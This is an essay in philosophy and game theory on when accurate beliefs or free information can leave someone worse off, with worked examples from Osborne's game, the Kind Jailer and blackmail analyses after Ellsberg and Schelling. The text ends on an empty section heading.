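# Blackmail, Signalling and the Cost of Accurate Beliefs

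## Two kinds of rationality and why they usually agree

True beliefs are usually worth having. Someone who knows when the last train leaves is more likely to catch it than someone who has the time wrong. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have found exceptions, and philosophers disagree about what to make of them. The exceptions arise because people respond to one another's beliefs, or to what they think those beliefs are. A blackmailer prefers a victim who will take the threat seriously, and a customer backs away from a salesman who plainly knows more about the car than he lets on. In cases like these, an accurate belief can leave someone worse off than ignorance would, and sometimes worse off than a false belief would.

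Whether ignorance or error could then count as rational depends on the goal by which one judges it. The philosopher Richard Foley argued in 1987 that to call anything rational is to judge how well someone is pursuing some goal. Blinov adopts this account in *Rationalities in Conflict* and argues that people should state the goal whenever they call a belief or an action rational, which they seldom do. Refusing to open a medical report may be rational if the goal is to enjoy a holiday, even though it is irrational if the goal is to learn about one's health. These judgments don't contradict each other because they concern different goals.

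Foley's epistemic goal, as quoted in Alston's *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1989), is to believe truths now and not to believe falsehoods now. The "now" means that a belief doesn't serve the goal by leading to true beliefs later. A student's inflated opinion of her talent might help her finish a physics degree and so learn many truths, but it doesn't make her beliefs more accurate today. Foley judges whether a belief serves the goal by the believer's own considered standards. Alston thinks this is too lenient, because a woman with boundless faith in her intuition could meet the standard by judging a stranger at a glance, though nobody would say that she knew anything about him.

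The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines epistemic rationality in terms of evidence, and *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013) starts from his definition. On this approach, *epistemic rationality* is believing what one's evidence supports, to the degree that it supports it. *Instrumental rationality* is choosing what best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs.

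Kelly denies that epistemic rationality is a special case of instrumental rationality. He tries not to find out how a film ends before he sees it, but if a friend blurts out the ending, he has every reason to believe it, even though believing it serves none of his goals. Brössel and colleagues reply that evidence gives a reason to believe relative to the goal of truth, and that this reason exists whether or not a person has that goal, just as there can be a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket even if the buyer cares nothing about money. Both sides agree that a belief doesn't become better supported because holding it would be useful.

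### Credences, payoffs and games

Evidence seldom settles a question, so beliefs come in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. In Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), for example, Ada is 65% sure that it will rain, so her credence in rain is 0.65. One traditional way to measure a credence is by betting prices. Wheeler explains in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that a man with credence 0.40 that a certain car is a lemon would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays one euro if the car is a lemon.

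An action's *expected payoff* is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by one's credence that it will come about. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of a bet that pays a dollar if the racehorse Red Rum wins and loses a dollar if he doesn't. If one's credence that he will win is 0.7, the bet has an expected payoff of $0.70 − $0.30, or 40 cents. Declining has an expected payoff of zero, so the bet is worth taking whenever the credence is above one half.

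Blinov's version of the Prisoners' Dilemma puts two suspects, Ann and Peter, in separate cells. Each serves one year if both keep silent and nine years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. A *best reply* is the action that gives a player the best outcome, given what she expects the others to do. Whatever Ann expects Peter to do, her best reply is to confess. If he keeps silent, she goes free instead of serving one year, and if he confesses, she serves nine years instead of ten. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both to confess, although both would prefer mutual silence.

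A player's *type* is her private characteristics, about which the other players have only credences. For example, a used-car dealer knows whether she sells sound cars or lemons, but her customers have to guess. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that no other student knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Much of the trouble that accurate beliefs cause arises when facts become common knowledge in this way.

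### Why free information can't hurt a lone chooser

When nobody else is involved, the two kinds of rationality agree, and the Savage-Good theorem shows why. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before choosing. The theorem states that for a lone chooser, the value of free information is never negative. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and another statistician, I. J. Good, published a short proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in manuscript pages that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson had a proof in print by 1931.

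For the proof, let p(e) be the chooser's credence that her inquiry will yield the finding e, let V(a | e) be the expected payoff of action a after she learns e, and let a* be the action she would choose without inquiring.

1. For every finding e, the best action given e does at least as well as a*: max V(a | e) ≥ V(a* | e).
2. Weight each side by p(e) and add up over the findings: Σ p(e) max V(a | e) ≥ Σ p(e) V(a* | e).

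The left side of the second line is the expected payoff of learning first, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing now. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can give each American state the tax regime that raises the most income there will raise at least as much in total as one that must impose a single regime on all fifty, since the single regime is always among its options.

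Information has value for a choice only if it might change the choice, and a small bet shows the size of the gain. Suppose that the world is in state A or state B, that a bet pays 1 for naming the true state and nothing otherwise, and that the chooser's credence in A is 0.75. Without further information she names A and expects 0.75. A perfect free test raises her expected payoff to 1, so it is worth 0.25. A test that is right 90% of the time in either state raises it to 0.9. A test that is right only 60% of the time in either state is worth nothing, because even when it points to B, her credence in A is still two thirds and she still names A.

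The theorem guarantees an improvement on average, but learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in has a payoff of 8 whatever the weather, while going out has a payoff of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. At first she prefers to stay in, since going out has an expected payoff of only 7. Then she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. This raises the expected payoff of going out to 10, so she goes out, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. She was still right to find out whether it was raining, because doing so had an expected payoff of about 9.3 before she knew the answer, compared with 8 for staying in.

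All this assumes that the information is correct and free. Ahmed and Salow read "free" strictly, to mean that getting the information takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. The chooser must also maximise expected payoff, and be sure that after learning the result she will revise her credences properly and go on maximising. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who should skip an experiment because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

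Finally, choosing to learn must not change the state of the world or what the available actions are worth. Skyrms takes his illustration from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which leaves it useless. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not see a plot summary first, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel.

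Some philosophers think the theorem can fail even for someone choosing alone. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty unmarked positions and a single hand, which a quick glance can place only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. So whenever the true position is odd, looking raises the viewer's credence in "even" to two thirds, and whenever it is even, looking raises her credence in "odd" to two thirds. Suppose she can bet on either answer, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking she will buy neither bet, and after looking she will always buy the losing one. The theorem's proof assumes that the possible findings exclude one another, but here they overlap, so she can't tell exactly which finding she has received. Not everyone accepts this description of what a glance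 teaches. Wheeler finds a different gap in the theorem, for people whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Both limits come from imprecise perception or imprecise credences, and would arise even if no one else were around.

### What another player changes

The last condition fails far more often because of other people than because of damp matches. For a player in a game, the state of the world includes what everyone else will do, and that may depend on what they think she knows. In the earlier bet, which pays 1 for naming the true state, suppose the man paying the prize will call the bet off if he sees her take the test. The test is still perfect and free. She expects 0.75 if she doesn't take it, gets nothing if she takes it in front of him, and gets 1 if she takes it without his knowing. The knowledge is as useful as before, and she loses only because he sees her acquire it.

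Savage thought it almost obvious that information could do no harm, because a person is always "free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler). That freedom doesn't help her against the man with the prize. She may ignore the result and name A as she would have done anyway, but he has already withdrawn the bet. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a standard case of the same kind from economics. A firm that sees its rival's output before setting its own can earn less than if both had chosen without seeing the other's output, because the rival, knowing that the firm will look, produces more.

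The same point applies to beliefs as to learning. Blinov discusses Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should come to believe in God for the sake of the reward, even if the evidence is thin. The argument works only because a second agent can read the believer's mind directly and reward or punish her for what she believes. Humans can't read minds this way, but they can infer a good deal about each other's beliefs from faces, voices, habits and past choices. An *observable belief* is one that others can detect, at least in part, and respond to. Such a belief affects its owner's payoff both by guiding her own choices and by influencing other people's. The Savage-Good theorem covers only the first effect.

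### Four ways to profit from a belief

It does not immediately follow that false beliefs are beneficial. Suppose a dealer has a car with a failing gearbox, and a customer will pay 5,000 for it if he thinks she trusts the car and 3,000 if he thinks she doesn't. Four different things might get her the extra 2,000, and people often confuse them.

Whatever the seller thinks of the car, the customer may believe that she trusts it, perhaps because she has a good reputation in the town. She may never have had the gearbox examined, in which case she lacks a true belief about it and can honestly say that she knows of no fault. She may falsely believe that the gearbox is sound. Or she may know how bad it is and act as if she believed otherwise, naming a firm price and keeping a straight face.

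The dealer makes the same money whether she is bluffing or sincerely mistaken about the car, but the risks differ. A bluffing dealer may give herself away, though she can stop bluffing once the customer has gone. A sincerely mistaken dealer keeps acting on her false belief in everything else she does. She will include a long warranty because she expects it to cost her nothing, and she may drive her own children home in the car.

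The four dealers also differ in epistemic rationality. The dealer with the good name and the dealer with the straight face can both have beliefs that fit their evidence perfectly. Whether the dealer who never looked is epistemically rational depends on the standard. Blinov counts acquiring as much knowledge as possible among the epistemic goals, and she falls short of that goal. But she meets Foley's narrower goal, and the definition in terms of the evidence one has, as long as she is no more confident in the gearbox than her scanty evidence allows. Even the dealer with the false belief may be epistemically rational, if a competent mechanic told her that the gearbox was fine. The two kinds of rationality diverge only when she believes in the car against her evidence, and even then one has to ask whether a reputation, a decision not to look or decent acting would have earned her the same 2,000.

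Some false beliefs benefit the believer even if nobody else knows about them. Brössel and colleagues mention a grieving mother who wants to believe, for her own comfort, that her dead son was a good person, whether or not he was. Her belief would console her just as well if she kept it secret. Game theory can't help answer the questions raised by beliefs whose only benefit is comfort, so we can leave them aside.

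## How knowing more can leave a player worse off

The man called off his bet because he saw the player take the test. Information can also leave a player worse off in games where nobody withdraws an offer or punishes anyone for getting it. A standard example comes from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld works through it in SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides for a summer school on probability.

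### Osborne's game

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row chooses T or B, and Column chooses L, M or R. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and both players start with credence 0.5 in each. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. ε is positive and at most one half.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Row plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| State 1, Row plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
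| State 2, Row plays T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Row plays B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

L is the safe choice for Column because it gives him the same payoff in both states. M and R are gambles that each give him 1.5 times L's payoff in one state and nothing in the other.

Suppose first that neither player knows the state.

1. If Row plays B, L pays Column 2, while M and R each pay him 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If Row plays T, L pays him 2ε and the gambles average 1.5ε. So L is his best choice whatever Row does.
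2. Row can work this out. Against L, B pays her 2 and T pays her 1, so she plays B.
3. Each player gets 2, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that Column learns the state before choosing, and that Row knows he has learned it but doesn't know the state herself.

1. In state 1, R pays Column more than L does, whether Row plays T or B. In state 2, M does. So he will never play L.
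2. Row can work this out too. B would now pay her nothing, while T pays her 1, so she plays T.
3. Column gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5. If ε is 0.1, he gets 0.3.

Row's payoff also falls, from 2 to 1, so both players would rather Column never learned the state. Seidenfeld adds that the result is the same if Row also learns it.

Column would gladly follow Savage's suggestion and ignore what he has learned. But if he has seen that the state is 1 and tells Row that he will play L anyway, she has no reason to believe him, because R gives him a higher payoff than L whatever she does. A less accurate test would have done no harm, because L remains Column's best choice as long as his credence in each state stays below two thirds. With a test that is right only 60% of the time, both players would still get 2.

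### Knowing and being thought to know

In the second version of the game, Column knows the state and Row knows that he does. One can separate these two facts. A third version appears in Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, where Column learns the state but Row wrongly believes that he is still ignorant. She plays B, and he gets 3. There is also a fourth case, in which Column is ignorant but Row wrongly thinks that he knows. He plays L, she plays T, and he gets 2ε. Column's payoffs in the four cases are these:

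| | Row thinks he is ignorant | Row thinks he knows |
|---|---|---|
| Column is ignorant | 2 | 2ε |
| Column knows the state | 3 | 3ε |

Knowing the state raises Column's payoff by half, whatever Row thinks. But Row's belief that he knows hurts him, even when it is false. If her credence that he knows is q, her expected payoff is 2(1 − q) from B and 1 from T, so she switches to T once q exceeds one half. Column therefore gains by staying ignorant only if Row can see, or at least has reason to think, that he has done so.

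In the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, which Wheeler summarises, dealers lose customers because buyers know how much more the dealers know about the cars. Dealers usually respond by sharing what they know, through certificates and warranties. Wheeler points out that the market could also recover if dealers were as ignorant as their customers.

Seidenfeld argues that the Savage-Good theorem doesn't apply here because the choice to learn changes what the other player does. Column can be sure that Row will play B if he chooses the version of the game in which he stays ignorant, and T if he chooses the version in which he learns. Seidenfeld considers the other person's involvement a side issue, since a lone chooser can have the same trouble, as Costello did when he tested his match by lighting it.

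Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to how people usually describe such examples. They compare the equilibria of two separate games and say that only one player has gained information. But in Osborne's second game Row's information has changed too, because she has learned something about Column. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game, in which the other players can't tell which situation they are in. He proves that a player whose information alone improves can't be worse off at equilibrium.

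Osborne's payoffs show why. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Column learns the state, and Row never sees the result, so she has to choose the same way in either case. Because her choice is fixed, Column is in the same position as someone deciding alone, and he does better if he knows the state. He can still lose by learning it when Row knows that he has, but Neyman's theorem implies that the whole loss comes from her response.

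Secrecy may not be enough to make free information worth having for players whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Wheeler found a gap in the Savage-Good theorem for these players, and Liu gives a game in which one of them would refuse free information even though her opponent would never know she had it.

### The Kind Jailer

Ann and Peter, the two prisoners, can lose by learning something even though neither would lose by learning it alone. In Blinov's game of the Kind Jailer, they belong to a gang that has just voted on whether to kill any member who helps the investigator. Neither prisoner knows the result. Each has credence 0.5 that the proposal passed, and that is common knowledge between them. Each thinks death as bad as 50 years in prison. These are Ann's losses in years, and Peter's are the same with the names exchanged:

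| | Proposal failed | Proposal passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep silent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann confesses, Peter keeps silent | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Ann keeps silent, Peter confesses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both confess | 9 | 59 | 34 |

As long as Ann doesn't know the result, silence is better for her whatever Peter does. It means 1 year rather than 25 if he also keeps silent, and 10 rather than 34 if he confesses. Peter reasons the same way, so both keep silent and each serves one year.

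A sympathetic jailer then offers to find out how the vote went. To be fair to both, he will tell them only if both want to know. If they learn that the proposal passed, they will keep silent and serve one year each. If they learn that it failed, they are back in the ordinary Prisoners' Dilemma, so they will confess and serve nine. They can therefore expect to serve five years each if they accept the offer, compared with one if they refuse.

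The example also works without even odds. When there is no penalty, confessing saves Ann exactly one year whatever Peter does, so any credence above 2% in a penalty worth 50 years keeps her silent. With a credence of 10%, the prisoners would still serve one year each if they stayed ignorant, but they would expect to serve 8.2 years each if they accepted the jailer's offer.

Ann's own knowledge does her no harm here. Suppose the jailer had offered to inform each prisoner separately. If only Ann asks, she goes free when the proposal has failed and serves one year when it has passed, so she expects half a year instead of one. She needn't hide from Peter that she knows, because silence is still his best reply, even though he then expects five and a half years. If he asks too, they expect five years each. Whatever the other does, each expects half a year less by asking, so both ask and end up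 worse off than if neither had. The choice whether to learn is then itself a Prisoners' Dilemma, which the jailer prevents by insisting on telling both or neither.

Basu and Weibull (2024) construct a harsher case in *A knowledge curse*. Two people each choose A or B without knowing which of two equally likely states they are in. A has a higher average payoff whatever the other person does, so both choose it. They get 4 each in the first state and 102 each in the second. If they learn the state before choosing, they still choose A in the first. In the second, B gives each of them 1 more than A whatever the other does, so both choose B and get only 2 each. Their average payoff falls from 53 to 3.

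Yet an informed person in this game expects half a unit more than an ignorant one, however many others know. If learning lowers a person's payoff by less than that, everyone learns. People can remain ignorant if they mostly meet other ignorant people, because they then keep the benefits of all acting cautiously and without mistakes. Basu and Weibull suggest that something similar could happen in an epidemic. People who don't know which strain is going round may all find masks worth wearing, but once they learn that it is a milder one, each may stop, even if they would all be better off continuing.

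### When everyone learns at once

In a market, other people's responses affect a player through prices. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn next year in one state and 80 in the other. They can trade claims to corn in either state. Someone who learns privately that the good state is coming can sell her claims on the bad one, which only she knows to be worthless, and buy about 133 more units for the good one. If everybody learns it, the price of those claims falls to zero at once, so nobody can sell them and each person ends up with the 200 units she would have had anyway.

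Public news can make people worse off when their holdings differ. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, his neighbour's does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, both will agree to split whatever grows, which guarantees them 50 sacks each. If a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who will have a good harvest has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer still expects 50 sacks on average, but he will now get either 100 or none.

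Hirshleifer concludes that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before they trade. An announcement after trading wouldn't hurt them. The conclusion also weakens if people can still decide what to produce, because the farmers would then have to weigh the lost insurance against the forecast's help in choosing their crops.

An outsider who can charge for silence has some control over the game. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study such an outsider, whom they call the maven. The maven knows something that matters to the players and can decide what to tell them. They define his power as the set of outcomes that he can turn into the game's only Nash equilibrium by what he passes on. In Osborne's game, a maven who knew the state could charge Column up to 1 for telling him secretly, since that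 raises Column's payoff from 2 to 3. The maven could also charge Column up to 2 − 3ε for not telling him in front of Row.

### Where information can't hurt

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player is never worse off with better information, even if her opponent knows she has it. At equilibrium she gets exactly what she can guarantee herself against any opponent. More information can't reduce that amount because she is free to ignore it, as in Savage's argument, and play as she would have without it.

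Information can leave Column worse off in Osborne's game because the players' interests partly coincide. Being informed raises the payoff he can guarantee himself from 2ε to 3ε. But when he was ignorant he was getting 2, far more than he could guarantee, because it suited Row to play B.

Information is also safe when the players' interests coincide completely. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001) prove that everyone benefits from information if, once the players have it, a single combination of payoffs is best for everybody. Two friends who want to meet at whichever café is open are in a game like this. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any range of possible payoffs in which the best result for one player isn't the best for another, there is a game with those payoffs in which somebody does better at an equilibrium with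 less information.

Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies people who learn from the choices of someone better informed, as an employer may learn from an applicant's choice of education. The employer could test applicants before they make that choice. The test gives her some information, but applicants may respond by behaving in ways that reveal less. Whitmeyer shows that the test never hurts her if there are only two kinds of applicant, provided that she cares about education only for what it reveals and that the players reach the equilibrium that is best for her. With three kinds of applicant and three possible decisions, the test can leave her worse off.

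Learning about one's own values seems safer than learning about the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) finds that a player can expect to gain, even in a zero-sum game, when she comes to distinguish between versions of what she had treated as a single option.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* proves a much more pessimistic theorem. In all but exceptional cases, some small change to what a player observes gives her less information and a higher expected payoff. This holds even in zero-sum games. It is compatible with the result of Gensbittel and colleagues because the two results define "less information" differently. For Gensbittel and colleagues, a player has worse information if she gets the same signal with noise added. The pessimistic theorem measures information by a single number, such as how much a signal reveals on average, and allows the signal to change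 in any way.

By that measure, a driver choosing between two roads gains information if she swaps a report on which road has ice for an exact count of the county's lorries. She will drive less safely, but not because of any other player. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz rejected single-number measures because such measures make information look harmful even to someone choosing alone. The theorem is very general, but it gives little reason to think that most games resemble Osborne's.

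### Ignorance and false belief

Column does well in ignorance without believing anything false. His evidence supports his credence of 0.5 in each state. That credence is also well calibrated, meaning that over many such games, the states to which he gave a credence of 0.5 would be true about half the time. The same goes for Ann and Peter. The only player who gains from someone's error is Column in Liu's version, where Row's error makes her miss the payoff of 1 she could have had by playing T.

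Whether Ann is irrational to turn down the jailer's offer depends on the standard, as it did for the dealer who never had her gearbox examined. Blinov judges the prisoners by the goal of acquiring knowledge, so he calls their refusal epistemically irrational, though he thinks it is rational when they consider all their goals. Ann has done nothing wrong under the definition based on the evidence one has. The same applies to someone who makes himself hard to reach so that nobody can deliver a threat to him, a tactic the economist Thomas Schelling discussed.

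On this definition, the conflict begins once the evidence has arrived. Suppose Column has already seen that the state is 1. If he could return to a credence of 0.5, and Row could see that he had, she would play B, he would play L, and he would get 2 again instead of 3ε. But that credence, which was rational before he looked, would now go against his evidence. Ann can't always stay ignorant by refusing to listen, either. If the jailer's face reveals the result while he is making his offer, she already has the evidence and can't reasonably keep her credence at 0.5.

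Blinov also suggests that shared ideologies, such as myths, taboos and prejudices, may persist because they make up for failures of imperfect markets. The Kind Jailer doesn't quite support this, because Ann and Peter only lack knowledge, while people who hold a myth believe something against their evidence. The parallel would be closer if both prisoners had learned for certain that the gang voted the proposal down. If they believed their evidence, they would confess and serve nine years each. If both convinced themselves that the gang would kill them for talking, they would keep silent and serve one year each.

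But each would still do better knowing the truth, whatever the other believed. If Ann is deceived and Peter isn't, he confesses and goes free while she serves ten years.

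## Blackmail and what the victim believes

A false belief about the gang's vote would help Ann only if Peter held one too, and even then she would be gaining from his mistake. A victim of blackmail, however, can gain from a false belief that only she holds. A blackmailer chooses whom to threaten, and if her belief makes him think she won't pay, he has little reason to choose her.

### Threats, trades and warnings

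Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something if the other person doesn't comply, although one would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. A landowner who says he will shoot a trespasser is making a threat. If he says he will call the police, Schelling calls it a warning, because the landowner would want to call them anyway.

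A threat can be hard to tell from a trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Once she has made the demand, this looks like an ordinary bargain, since both of them do better if he pays than if she presses the button. But if Alice had expected to get nothing from Bob, she would not have pressed the button, and he would have kept all his money. By contrast, a customer who fails to agree on a price with a shopkeeper is no worse off than if they had never met.

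Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the *baseline*, and they disagree about how to choose it. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines in 1969: what would normally happen, and what morality requires. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick counted it as a threat because the slave would prefer the moral baseline.

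Blackmail doesn't fit the moral baseline well, because the blackmailer often threatens to do something he has a right to do. In one of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. A criminal has no right to other people's silence, so reporting him doesn't leave him worse off than he is entitled to be. Some theorists still consider the proposal illegitimate because they see no proper connection between the report and the demand.

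The useful baseline for judging how a victim's beliefs affect her is what the other person would do if he expected to get nothing from her. Suppose everyone knows that a certain woman can't hear any proposal. This protects her from a blackmailer who would keep quiet if he expected nothing from her, because he has no reason to approach her. But it also makes her miss good trades, and if she trespasses, the landowner will call the police whether or not she heard his warning. It also hurts her if a journalist was going to print her secret anyway and would have taken a small sum to drop the story. By this baseline, the journalist's offer is a trade, however unpleasant.

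### The critical risk

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) analyses how a victim should respond to a threat. Ellsberg, an economist, first gave it as a lecture in 1959. He took one of his examples, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, from a newspaper. A grey-haired woman in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. A glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge, and the teller gave her $3,420.

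In Ellsberg's game the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept her choice or punish her. Suppose the demand is 40 and the punishment would do 100 worth of harm. These are the victim's losses:

| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Victim complies | 40 | 40 |
| Victim resists | 0 | 100 |

Let D be the demand, H the harm, and p the victim's credence that the threatener will punish her if she resists.

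1. If she complies, she loses D.
2. If she resists, she expects to lose pH.
3. She does better to comply when pH > D, or in other words when p > D/H.

Here the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. Casselman puts the bank teller's losses at 20 for handing over the money and 100 for the acid, which gives a threshold of 0.2. By those figures, the teller was right to pay even if he was 75% sure the glass held only water.

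Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls this kind of threshold the *critical risk*, the probability at which someone is indifferent between two choices. He was writing about nuclear war, where Soviet leaders would prefer to attack first if their credence in an American attack rose above their critical risk. He wanted American planners to raise that threshold so that an ambiguous alarm wouldn't be enough to start a war. A blackmailer wants his victim's critical risk to be low. He can lower it by asking for less or by threatening something worse, though a worse threat may be harder to believe. Schelling says that threatening drivers with prison for overtime parking would be excessive only if they thought the threat too awful to be real.

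Paying can also cost more than the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in may encourage other people to make threats. If a victim who pays 40 now expects to pay another 40 next year, the total cost is 80, and she should resist unless her credence that the blackmailer will punish her is above 0.8.

Accurate beliefs can protect a victim at this stage, because most threats are hard to believe. If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button will cost Alice $500 and get her nothing. His critical risk is only 0.1, since she wants $1,000 and could destroy $10,000. But if he knows that she cares only about money and that they will never deal with each other again, his credence that she will press the button should be lower still. To be believed, she has to change her incentives or his view of them. Ellsberg lists four ways to do this: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably,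 put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or seem irrational. Schelling adds that the threatener might hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat.

### Why it can hurt to be rational

Once a threat is credible, a victim who hears it, understands it and calculates correctly will pay, which makes her worth threatening. Schelling concludes that it isn't "a universal advantage in situations of conflict to be inalienably and manifestly rational". The word "manifestly" matters because a victim's good sense can attract threats only if the threatener knows about it. Similarly, Column lost in Osborne's game because Row believed that Column knew the state.

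Schelling gives many examples of people who are safer because they lack some ability, but few of them involve a change in what the victim believes. One is the person who can't hear or understand a threat. In another, a man with a gun and six bullets holds up twenty people. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six people, and he might surrender if they could tell him they were willing. But if he understands only a foreign language, they can't threaten him. He is safer because he lacks a true belief about what they will do, and he doesn't need to believe anything false.

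Other examples only remove an option. A man can protect himself from extortion by having his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. He may understand and believe the threat, but he can't pay. Schelling also mentions a former English law that made it a serious crime to pay off coastal pirates. A shipowner could still pay, but it would cost him more. If the demand was 40, the harm 100 and the legal penalty equivalent to 70, paying would cost him 110, so he would refuse even if he was certain that the pirates would carry out their threat.

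A secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted. He still knows what he did, but a landlord who wants to punish him for voting the wrong way can't find out. Any punishment would be unrelated to his vote, so threatening him is pointless. The ballot protects the voter by keeping the landlord ignorant, and it doesn't require the voter to be uninformed or irrational.

Schelling says one can describe several of these defences as impairments of rationality if one wishes. The description is misleading for a man with frozen assets, who cannot use his money but reasons as well as he did before. He would gain nothing further by losing his judgment too.

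Ignorance or disbelief protects the victim only if the threatener discovers it before he commits himself. Schelling writes that it does no good to be incredulous or out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat that the threatener can no longer take back. A deaf man can't hear the demand, so if nobody has noticed that he is deaf, he will be punished for not paying. Schelling thinks that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief may be the best defence, because it may be more convincing than a pretence. But he adds that if it doesn't convince the threatener, both sides lose.

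### A false belief about the harm

Suppose a blackmailer has letters that would cost a woman 100 if he published them. He demands 40 to return them, and he always publishes if a victim refuses. Since he gains nothing by publishing, he approaches only people he expects to pay.

If the woman's beliefs are accurate, she knows that refusing would cost her 100, so she pays 40. If she sincerely believed that publication would cost her only 30, she would refuse to pay 40 even if she were certain that he would publish. A blackmailer who could see this would leave her alone, and she would lose nothing. Ellsberg's matrix doesn't include this gain, because it begins after the threat. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* sets out a version of blackmail that includes the blackmailer's earlier choice of whether to make a threat. The victim loses 2 if she gives in to a threat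 and 10 if she doesn't, but nothing if the blackmailer never makes one.

A small error wouldn't help her. If she put the harm from publication at 50, she would still pay 40 to prevent it. The result also depends on the price being fixed. A blackmailer who could adjust his demand might ask her for 29 instead of giving up. She would then pay, but her error would still help her, because he could have asked for 99 if she had known the true harm.

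The blackmailer may also wrongly expect the victim to pay. If so, he threatens her, she refuses, and he publishes, so she loses 100. If he makes this mistake with probability q, she loses 100q on average, compared with the 40 she would have paid if her beliefs were accurate. So her false belief benefits her only if q is below 0.4.

This is the same number as the critical risk, because in both cases she is comparing a certain loss of 40 with some chance of losing 100. But the critical risk concerns whether a blackmailer will carry out a threat he has already made, which this one always does, while q is the probability that he will make the threat at all. If he does make it, the belief has already failed to protect her, and she would be better off if she could give it up at once and pay.

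A mistake about the blackmailer could have the same effect as a mistake about the harm. If she knew that publication would cost her 100 but wrongly thought he was only 30% likely to publish, she would expect refusal to cost 30 and would again refuse to pay 40. Neither mistake has to be irrational. If a sensible friend who had read the letters assured her that nobody would care about them, her belief could be false but well supported, like that of the dealer whose mechanic told her that the gearbox was fine.

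The woman will act on her belief in other situations too. If she thinks the letters are nearly harmless, she may leave them in an unlocked drawer. Suppose this adds 15 to her expected losses, because the letters might become public without a blackmailer. Her error now benefits her only if 100q + 15 is less than 40, so q has to be below 0.25. This assumes that a blackmailer is certain to get the letters. If he might not, she still risks the leak but may never need the protection her belief gives her. Even if no blackmailer could misread her, the chance of meeting one would have to be above 37.5% for the false belief to benefit her overall.

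People can also benefit when others know that exposure would hurt them. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner might reassure him by confessing to a crime of his own, or even by committing one in front of him, so that each could expose the other. This wouldn't work if the kidnapper could see that the prisoner expected exposure to do him very little harm.

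### Blackmailers who don't look and victims who pretend

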